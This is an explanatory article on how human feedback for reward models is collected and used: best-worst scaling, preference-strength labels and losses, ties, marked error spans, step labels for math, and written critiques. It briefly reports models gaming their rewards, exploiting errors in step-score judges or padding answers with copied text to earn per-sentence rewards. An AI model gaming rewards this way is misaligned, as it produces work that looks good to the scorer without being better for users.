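Meta collected only one pair of answers for each prompt when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) says the main reason was to make the prompts as diverse as possible. A rater who reads four answers can either rank them, for up to 4.6 bits about one prompt, or make two choices, for up to two bits about two prompts. The higher bit count doesn't necessarily make ranking better for training, because it measures what the developer learns about those particular answers, and a reward model also has to score answers to prompts it has never seen.

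### Choosing only the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling falls between a simple choice and a full ranking. The rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Two picks therefore settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C.

The rater can respond in 12 ways (four choices of best, then three of worst), so the limit is log₂ 12 = 3.6 bits, exactly one less than for a full ranking. The rater still has to separate the best answer from the runner-up and the worst from the next worst, but doesn't have to rank the middle two. The method loses its advantage as the set grows. With nine answers, the two picks settle only 15 of 36 pairs and carry at most 6.2 of the 18.5 bits possible with a full ranking.

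A researcher can score each item by putting it in several sets and subtracting the share of sets in which raters called it worst from the share in which they called it best. An item that appears in eight sets and is called best in five and worst in one scores 0.5. This produces a graded scale without requiring raters to give numbers.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used best-worst scaling to measure how strongly language models praise their users. Two of the researchers labelled 1,909 sentences, first for whether they contained praise and what kind, then for its intensity. Their intensity judgments reached a weighted kappa of 0.750, a measure of agreement that penalises near misses less than large disagreements. That is good agreement on a quality with no natural unit, but the raters had designed the study themselves, and agreement under one method doesn't show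 whether a rating scale would have done worse.

### Training on the strength of a preference

Meta's raters had to choose the better of two answers, with no option to call them equal, and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). On new pairs, the reward model for helpfulness correctly predicted 80.7% of the choices marked significantly better, 67.5% of those marked better, 60.9% for slightly better, and 54.7% for negligibly better. Raters also agreed with one another more often when the answers differed more.

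A graded preference gives some indication of how far to trust the rater's choice, as well as how large the difference is between the two responses. Suppose raters are right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Overall they are right 80% of the time, and a developer who can't tell easy pairs from hard ones gets 0.28 bits of information per choice. A developer who can tell them apart gets 0.39 bits from the same choices. This benefit may shrink as models improve. As the Llama 2 models got better, a growing share of comparisons fell into the lowest grade.

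The Bradley-Terry loss has no place for a strength label, so developers have changed the loss. Meta subtracted a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

margin loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m).

To keep the loss low, the reward model now has to score the chosen answer, A, well above B when the rater saw a large difference. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a version that multiplies the margin m by a coefficient, which sets how much the label counts.

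Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the loss by the strength instead:

scaled loss = −m log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

This is like including a pair three times in the data if the rater called one answer "much better", and once if the rater called it "slightly better". The table uses their values of m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and shows the loss on two pairs rated "much better".

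| | Right order: A is 1 point ahead | Wrong order: A is 3 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.94 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is high even when the model has the order right, because a lead of one point falls short of the three the margin requires. Wang and colleagues worry that this can push a model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss is large mainly for serious mistakes, and it gives less weight to slight preferences, where raters make most of their errors.

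Meta found that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference but also pushed rewards towards two extremes, more strongly when the margin was larger. This could be a problem for reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) concludes that a margin has to be large enough to separate good answers from bad ones without penalising subtle differences too heavily.

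### Ties and "slightly better"

Neither of these losses can teach a reward model that a gap is small. Both keep falling as the chosen answer moves further ahead, even if the rater thought it only slightly better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoid this by turning each label into a target probability Z that A is better:

ordinal loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

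A plain win for A has Z = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A tie has Z = 0.5, and "slightly better" might have Z = 0.75. At Z = 0.75, the loss is 0.56 if A's reward is one point higher than B's and 0.80 if it is three points higher. The loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.1 points higher. For a tie, it is lowest when the rewards are equal.

The theory behind this requires that the label, averaged over raters, equal the share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80%. If raters can only choose a winner, 80% of them should say A. If they can also call a tie, 60% might say A and 40% "equal", which still averages to 0.8 when a tie counts as 0.5. The variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so a reward model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which feedback with more levels never makes a model more prone to fitting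 noise than simple choices do.

Real raters may not meet the condition, because "slightly better" normally describes the size of a difference, while Z describes how many people would notice or care about it. If one answer has one fewer spelling mistake, everybody might agree that it is slightly better, and the right target is then close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. The label then fits the loss, but raters have to estimate public opinion, which is a different and possibly harder task.

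Their experiments do not address this problem, because a strong existing reward model generated all the labels in a way that met the condition. They trained two small models on labels with two levels (a simple choice), three levels and five levels. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the smaller model's accuracy was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The larger model's accuracy was 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the gain came from adding a tie, and the fourth and fifth levels added little. On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were below half a point. The large gains on RewardBench are best treated as an upper estimate of what human raters could provide, because finer labels also pass on more of what the strong model had learned.

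Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties in a fixed set of 32,768 pairs. When a quarter to three quarters of the pairs were ties, both models scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on new pairs from the same dataset than they did with no ties. On RewardBench, the results rose and fell without a pattern. When every pair was a tie, training failed, because a model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same reward. At three quarters ties, only about 8,000 pairs had a winner, yet the models lost little or nothing, so tied pairs are worth keeping if raters have already spent time on them.

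OpenAI encouraged its raters to call similar answers equal, then dropped the ties before training. The older Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, keeps them by adding a threshold λ to Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λ e^r(B)).

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If λ = 1, there are no ties. If λ = 2 and the rewards are equal, each answer wins a third of the time and the other third are ties. Liu and colleagues object that λ needs tuning, that extra answer levels would need more thresholds, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. But raters differ in how readily they call a tie, as the experts on Chinese painting did, and a separate λ for each rater could account for that. If every tie is set to 0.5 instead, a rater who avoids close decisions can pull the two answers' rewards closer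 together.

### Ratings and graded preferences on the same answers

The losses above use labels differently, so a fair test of the labels needs the same prompts, answers and raters throughout. Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built such a dataset from about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five raters judged most pairs. They scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

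The guidelines tied each grade to a kind of difference. Raters were to choose "slightly better" when the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, but differed in style or taste. "Much better" applied, for example, when only one answer was correct. If everything else was equal, raters were to prefer the shorter answer. That rule settles close calls consistently, but it teaches the reward model a preference for brevity that the raters may not have had.

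Raters agreed only moderately on direction and strength together, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, removed the 10% of pairs where these three still differed widely, and removed another 22% where the average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878 on the remaining 7,118 pairs. Most of that rise comes from the selection, because discarding judgments that disagree is bound to raise agreement. The first figure is therefore the better guide to how reliably people grade preferences.

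The preferences matched the ratings much better than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where the two formats disagreed on most pairs. Here, the strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Raters saw both answers while scoring and gave their preference straight afterwards, and their judgments were averaged, all of which made the two formats more likely to agree. Even so, in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters consistently preferred one answer, which comparing the scores would have missed.

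Wang and colleagues trained three types of reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The first type learned the scores by regression, using the squared-error loss. The second learned the preferences, using one of the three Bradley-Terry losses. The third learned the scores by regression and then the preferences. The table gives their percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training loss | Preferences only | Scores, then preferences |
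|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression on all five qualities scored 92.4. Ratings and graded preferences therefore worked about equally well when training used the strength of the preference. With the scaled loss, the strength label added 1.2 points on its own and 1.0 in the combined model. With the margin loss, it added nothing on its own and 0.3 in the combined model, so the benefit of asking raters how strong their preference was depended on how the developer used the answer.

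These differences are small. With RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, chance alone moves a score near 93% by about half a point. The researchers also picked the best saved version of each model by its score on the same benchmark, which inflates all the scores. Removing unreliable labels mattered at least as much as the strength label. When the researchers kept all the judgments and the pairs with wide disagreement, the best combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.3. This is consistent with the calculation in bits, where a modest gain in reliability can add as much information as an extra answer level.

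Combining scores and preferences helped only when the model learned the scores first. Learning them after the preferences gave 92.2, perhaps because a Bradley-Terry model's rewards can settle far outside the 0 to 4 range of the scores. Fresh preferences also helped in the second stage, but replacing them with pairs derived from the helpfulness scores gave 92.9, no better than regression alone. That is partly because the model had already learned from the same scores, but it also supports the view that people notice things in a comparison that they don't record in a score.

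A further step called ExPO, which moves the model's weights further in the direction training had moved them, raised the best score to 94.1. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. After learning that 42 prompts partly overlapped with the benchmark, the researchers removed them and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, which then scored 93.3.

The strength label made little difference when training a language model directly on the preferences with DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, the plain, margin and scaled versions had win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each uncertain by nearly three points. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 58.6% with one algorithm and 85.0% with another, so the choice of algorithm had a far larger effect than the strength label.

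### Later practice

Strength labels have not become standard. Lambert notes in 2025 that most reward models still train on simple choices, and that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. Meta still collected four grades of preference but, according to Liu and colleagues, trained on the top two as if they were the same and discarded pairs with the lower two. The labels on the discarded pairs did show which pairs to leave out, but filtering data this way takes a lot of raters' time.

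Some researchers have tried to estimate the strength of a preference without asking raters. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human labels. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests using the difference between two scores from a strong language model, or the similarity of the two answers, on the assumption that similar answers differ little in quality. In a large dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, similarity fell as the difference in scores grew, but with a lot of variation. Similarity is a weak substitute for a rater who has read both answers, because two very different answers can be equally good, and a single wrong digit can ruin one of two nearly identical answers.

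## Does it pay to mark which part of an answer is good or bad?

Grades and rankings give more detail about how whole answers compare, but they don't show which part of an answer made the difference. If every rater chooses answer A about the moon landing even though it contains a false sentence, training rewards that sentence along with the rest. Working out which part of an answer led to a judgment is called the credit assignment problem.

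A rater who judges only whole answers often knows exactly where the fault is but has no way to record it. With many such judgments, a reward model can partly work out the location. If the same false claim appears in many rejected answers, and the sentences around it also appear in accepted ones, the model can learn that the claim lowers the score. This goes wrong when a fault tends to appear alongside something harmless. If long answers contain more mistakes, for instance, the model may learn to penalise length.

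A developer can get more precise judgments by showing raters smaller pieces of an output or by asking them to mark parts of the whole output.

### Judging shorter pieces

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with video instead of text. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, using comparisons between pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. Their reward model assigns a reward to every moment and assumes that a rater's choice depends on the totals:

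P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2).

The model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward of each clip. If a robot runs well for most of a clip and then stumbles, the rater's choice provides information only about the total, so the model has to learn from other clips which moments were bad. Single-frame clips would remove that problem because each total would be a single reward.

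Christiano and colleagues found longer clips much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame, though they give no figures for this. They also tested single frames on the robot tasks, with 700 simulated judgments, and concluded that they would have needed far more comparisons to match the results from clips.

Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, rating time rose roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true. A shorter clip would have taken almost as long to judge and given the model less to learn from, while a longer one would have taken more time for each frame's worth of information. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. An earlier project by Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour.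 Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

Later work explains the trade-off in clip length in more detail. *SP3O* (2026) analyses what happens when raters can view only a fixed total number of frames. Very short clips leave a constant error because the rater has to guess how the situation will develop after the clip ends. Longer clips give that guess less weight, but raters see fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) used simulated preferences and found that longer segments covered more of the agent's behaviour but gave information that was harder to use.

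Clips can also be too short to judge. In the Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to judge because they gave more context. Christiano and colleagues suggest that confusing short clips may explain why their system never got past the first level of Qbert when trained on human feedback.

Context is even more of a problem with text. A rater can't tell whether the fourth sentence of an answer is repetitive without reading the first three. Raters who judged each sentence as a separate task would have to keep rereading the same material. If they mark sentences in a complete answer, they read it once and need extra time only to make the marks.

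### Marking errors by type

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark errors in answers to factual questions, much as evaluators of machine translation do. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Raters marked three types of error, each tied to a different unit of text.

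| Type of error | Unit of text | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False, or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Raters marked whatever words they liked, and two raters seldom marked exactly the same ones, so the researchers kept only a yes or no for each unit. This discarded detail that raters could not supply reliably. The percentages still include agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. About half the parts of sentences used in training contained an error of the first type, and about three quarters of the answers were incomplete, the third type. If the answers judged by two raters had a similar mix, kappa is roughly 0.66 for the first type and 0.60 for the third.

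Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and the factual model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number and learns from pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss. In ordinary RLHF, the reward arrives only after the last word. Here it arrives as each unit ends:

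reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factual accuracy + 0.3 × completeness − penalty for drift.

The table leaves out the usual drift penalty and applies the rest to answer A about the moon landing, assuming the completeness model gives it 0.2.

| Text just written | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1969 three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket." | +0.30 | +0.50 | | +0.80 |
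| "They all walked on it," | +0.30 | | | +0.30 |
| "and they brought some rocks home." | +0.30 | −0.50 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The only negative reward falls on the sentence with the mistake. The factual model scores whole sentences, so the penalty also covers the true remark about the rocks.

The clearest evidence that the placement of rewards matters comes from another experiment by Wu and colleagues, which used no new human labels. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to avoid toxic text, using an existing classifier to score toxicity. One version received a single reward at the end, based on the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence for how much it had lowered the toxicity, or a penalty for how much it had raised it. These rewards and penalties add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ mainly in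 where the reward falls. Measured on the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, which may account for some of the difference.

For the factual questions, the researchers compared training on marked errors with training on ordinary preferences. They trained the reward models for errors on about 2,800 marked answers. The same group of raters also compared four answers to each question, which produced about 15,000 pairs, excluding ties, for a single preference reward model. The researchers then trained a system with each kind of feedback and asked raters to judge both on 200 new questions. Overall, raters preferred the system trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on preferences on 49 (24.5%),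 a difference that could easily be chance. The marked-error system's advantage in completeness, 39 questions against 19, is less likely to be chance. That system also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant material than the one trained on preferences. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it increased the amount of irrelevant or repetitive text.

The preference reward model was a weak baseline, predicting only 57.2% of new choices correctly, whereas the completeness model got 70.9% of its pairs right. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than one specific fault. They may be right, but a reward model that does little better than guessing is a poor guide to what preferences could achieve with a larger model or more data.

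Raters took about six minutes per question for either task, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback takes no longer to collect than preferences. However, the two tasks covered different amounts of text. In the marking task, the rater marked the errors in one answer, identified information in the passages that the answer had left out, and rewrote the answer to fix everything. In the preference task, the rater read four answers and judged six pairs. That is six minutes per answer for marking and a minute and a half for comparing. Raters would probably have finished sooner if they had compared only two answers, or marked errors without rewriting. The equal times therefore don't show how much time marking adds to a simple choice between two answers.

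Unlike preferences, separate labels let the developer change the balance between criteria later without going back to the raters. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became about 46% longer and the factual score rose from 0.76 to 0.86. But the separate rewards need to be balanced, because every sentence that appears accurate earns a reward and a language model can gain by adding more such sentences. When the researchers removed the relevance model entirely, answers became 76% longer and filled with text copied from the passages.

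### Turning marks into rewrites

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports how much time it adds to have raters mark passages as well as choose the better answer. Four raters read a demanding question, a source document and two long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons on a list and could add a comment. Then they chose the better answer and briefly explained why. The list, which included faults such as "too wordy" and "misrepresents what the source actually says", came from a pilot in which three other people explained their marks in their own words.

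The full task took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. A small increase is plausible when raters spend most of their time reading. CH-Wang and colleagues also argue that people who choose carefully already think about what is wrong with each answer, so recording it adds little time.

36 seconds is very little time for this much work. On average, raters marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones in each answer, and ticked 3.8 reasons for each mark. That comes to about ten marks and forty ticks for a pair of answers, which leaves 3.5 seconds to select each passage and give all the reasons for it. Either marking made the final choice much quicker, or the two times came from conditions that weren't fully comparable. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers collected the time for choosing alone, so the 9% is provisional.

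To get training pairs from the marks, CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama, which wrote the answers, revise them:

1. The model receives its original answer, the source document and all the marks and reasons from one rater.
2. It fixes the first disliked passage and outputs the complete revised answer.
3. It then fixes the next disliked passage in the revised answer, and continues from left to right until it has dealt with them all.
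4. Each version becomes the preferred answer in a training pair with the version just before it.

In answer B about the moon landing, a rater has marked "lunar module" and "descended from orbit" as too hard for a child. The first revision might change "lunar module" to "landing craft", and the second might change "descended from orbit" to "flew down to the moon". This produces two training pairs. Almost all the text within each pair is identical, so the difference in preference has to come from the edited words, and training doesn't have to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which words mattered.

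Each answer has 4.7 disliked passages on average, so two answers yield 9.4 pairs of this kind. The rater's own choice adds one more, for a total of 10.4, whereas choosing alone yields only one pair. The full task therefore takes about 44 seconds per pair, compared with about 419 for choosing alone.

CH-Wang and colleagues used 277 marked answers to test several kinds of training data. Human judges compared the resulting models, and the researchers converted their judgments into Elo scores. The intervals in the table are for each model's gap to the best one, not for its own score.

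| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Finished rewrites as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Choices between two answers (A/B) | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and its finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
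| Random sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | (best) |

The gap of 169 points between stepwise edits and A/B choices means that the model trained on edits should win about 73% of comparisons, or 51% to 81% across the interval. The human evaluation had only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, which is about 12 or 13 for each of the 21 pairings of seven models. A language model judged 2,898 comparisons and found a gap of 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291. Edits therefore probably did better than A/B choices, but the human results leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

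The cause is hard to identify because the conditions differed in several ways. The researchers trained the edit models in two stages, first on the finished rewrites as examples and then on the pairs. The A/B model skipped the first stage and started from the original Llama, because a developer who collects only choices has no rewrites. The first stage didn't improve the model by itself (the scores were 1377 and 1383), but it may have made the second stage more effective. The losses also differed. The researchers tried four for each kind of data and kept the best, which was DPO for the A/B choices and a variant designed for closely matched pairs for the edits. Ordinary DPO sometimes made the model collapse when the two texts in a pair were nearly the same.

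More importantly, the experiment had no condition in which Llama revised its answers without human marks. A model given the source document and asked to improve its own answer might find many of the same faults. The experiment shows that marking and rewriting together beat simple choices, but not how much the marks contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that a language model could supply the marks, but they did not test this.

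The paper also warns against judging the method by the number of pairs, since some may be worth more than others, and its results support this. The random sample of 277 edits scored only 14 points below the full set of 1,303, so the kind of pair mattered more than the quantity. Ten times as many pairs from a task did not provide ten times as much useful information. The method's efficiency should be judged against A/B choices, which scored 1465. The paper instead cites a rise from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more rater time, but 1612 is the score for finished rewrites, which require the same marks.

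Another concern is that the raters showed negligible agreement on exact passages and reasons. All four judged the same 100 items, and they agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault. One rater might mark the introduction and another the conclusion, and each might well accept the other's mark. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't check it by showing raters one another's marks. Some of the variation could also be real disagreement about taste.

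How much a missing mark matters depends on how training uses the marks. In the method of Wu and colleagues, a sentence without a mark counts as free of errors, so a fault the rater overlooks becomes a wrong label. In the method of CH-Wang and colleagues, an unmarked passage produces no training pair. Developers who want to ask for only one or two marks per answer would therefore do better with rewrites. The score for the random sample, which had one edit per answer on average, suggests this could work.

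### Labelling steps in reasoning

A mathematical solution divides naturally into steps, and a computer can often check the final answer easily. A developer can therefore choose between outcome labels, which record whether the final answer is right, and step labels, which record whether each step is right.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For step labels, raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable raters and ambiguous problems, the researchers had labels for 1,560 solutions, or 9,856 steps. Outcome labels needed no raters, so they could collect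 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems.

Reward models trained on each kind of label helped to pick the best of 96 solutions to a new problem. The chosen solution had the wrong final answer 14.8% of the time with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Among solutions that reached the right answer, raters found mistakes in the reasoning of 4.4% with outcome labels and 3.5% with step labels. The raters disagreed too much for that second difference to be meaningful. The 4.4% figure would be 0.6% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 8.3% if only one did.

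Step labels may have added so little because the reward model trained on outcomes had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than calculating the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether step labels could replace outcome labels, because the researchers started the step model from the outcome model.

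A language model that learned from final answers without a reward model reasoned worse than one trained to imitate solutions written by people. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, but 19.8% of the first model's solutions with a right answer contained a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the second. In one example, a character uses six face masks a day and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. It explains that "there are 2 days in a day" but correctly answers 12, so the solution would be marked fully correct if it were labelled by outcome alone.

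*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and raters marked each step positive, negative or, in doubtful cases, neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, raters had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

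In a small first phase, raters labelled several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were wrong. This was slow, and raters spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the main phase, they labelled complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

Having raters stop at the first error limits their work, and it loses less information than one might expect. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each step has the same chance of being wrong if all the earlier steps are right. The table shows how much information a perfectly reliable rater's answer would provide.

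| Chance of an error at each step | Solutions with no error | Information in a right-or-wrong verdict | Information in the position of the first error | Steps read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.93 bits | 3.05 bits | 6.5 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.19 bits | 2.85 bits | 3.2 |

On hard problems, almost every solution contains an error, so a verdict of "wrong" gives the developer hardly any information, but the position of the first error is still informative. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument and believe it explains why step labels did so well. They add that without a final answer to check against, a rater has to find the first mistake just to judge a solution wrong, so recording its position takes almost no extra effort. Where a computer can check the final answer, as in MATH, the outcome label needs no rater, so all the time raters spend on steps is extra.

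The step-based reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, but lowering one of them to 0.30 reduces the score to 0.25. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and the solution this model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on outcomes did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-based model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

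The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the step model, drawn at random. For the step model, the researchers selected wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly, because the model learns more from a rater's correction when it is mistaken. In a later simulation, they estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

To compare the two kinds of feedback fairly, Lightman and colleagues used the large step model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Some received its label for each step, and others only its verdict on whether the whole solution was correct. The models trained on step labels made clearly better choices at every dataset size. Both kinds of label came from the same step judgments, so the advantage must come from knowing where the error was. The toxicity experiment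 had a similar design, and both support the view that locating a fault helps even when the judge is the same. However, neither used human labels directly, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain when raters make mistakes.

The results of Uesato and colleagues fit this picture if scale matters, because they had about one eightieth as many step labels as Lightman and colleagues. In simulations by Lightman's group, a small set of step labels also did about as well as a large set of outcome labels. Step labels did better when the two sets were the same size.

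### Step labels without raters

Few developers can afford 800,000 human judgments, and later projects have mostly tried to produce step labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method. A language model completes the solution many times from one step, and a computer counts how many completions reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed after the third step but none succeed after the fourth, the fourth step is probably wrong.

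Such a label measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A model may make a mistake, correct it later and still reach the right answer, or it may fail to finish a sound but difficult argument. The method also requires a known final answer, so it works best where outcomes could already be labeled without human effort.

Reward models that score individual steps have not always worked well on new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that existing models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than general language models asked to check each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which extends step labels to instructions for biology experiments, also notes that the ProcessBench and PRMBench benchmarks have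 revealed the limits of such models.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model trained against such a judge can learn to exploit regular errors in the step scores without reasoning any better. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by using their reward model only to choose among finished solutions.

Many developers now do without a reward model on problems that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the code it has written, and bases the reward on the result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a model trained to judge each step brings back the opacity and the opportunities for gaming that this method removed. It proposes using programs to check intermediate steps as well, which would give detailed rewards without raters or a trained judge.

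That works only where a program can define what a correct step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that this is why research on step rewards has concentrated on formal reasoning. When a system searches for documents and answers from them, somebody or something also has to judge whether what it found supports each step. Checking only the final answer doesn't solve the original credit assignment problem, and would still give full marks to the solution with two days in a day.

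## Do written critiques repay the time they take?

A step label shows where a solution goes wrong, but not what the mistake is or how to fix it. A critique can identify the mistake, explain why it is wrong and give the correction. For answer A about the moon landing, a rater might write, "Collins stayed in orbit, so say that two of them walked on it."

A reward model learns from numbers or choices, so it can't use a written critique directly, but developers have found several other ways to use one. A language model can revise the answer according to the critique and then be trained on the revision. A separate model can learn to write critiques like the raters' own. A reward model that writes out its reasoning can be trained to match what raters wrote. Some developers ask for reasons only to make raters think harder about their choice, and never train on the text.

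### Training on revised answers

The method of training on revisions comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. It has four steps:

1. InstructGPT summarises a Reddit post, and a person writes a critique of the summary.
2. InstructGPT receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes 20 revised summaries.
3. A program picks the revision closest in meaning to the critique, since critiques often describe what a better summary would contain.
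4. GPT-3 learns to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

The researchers wrote 100 critiques themselves and trained a model on summaries revised using them. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred this model's summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the seven-point difference between the first two models could be chance. The experiment also did not include a baseline trained on comparisons of the same material.

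In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues added that baseline and used 5,000 posts. For each post, a paid rater chose between two summaries, wrote a critique of the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary from scratch. The language model now produced five revisions and picked the best by answering yes-or-no questions about whether each one followed the critique.

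The table shows how the revisions compared with the original summaries, before any training.

| Type of revision | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main fault in the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique, one of five at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The first row is the control missing from the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues. A model asked to improve its own summary does so to some extent without any help. The critique added 4.5 points to the preference rate, and selection added another 5.2. The critique had a much larger effect on whether the revision fixed the fault that the rater cared about.

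The revision the model picked beat a random one 56% of the time, but simply picking the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. Length probably helped because 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, which a longer summary is more likely to include.

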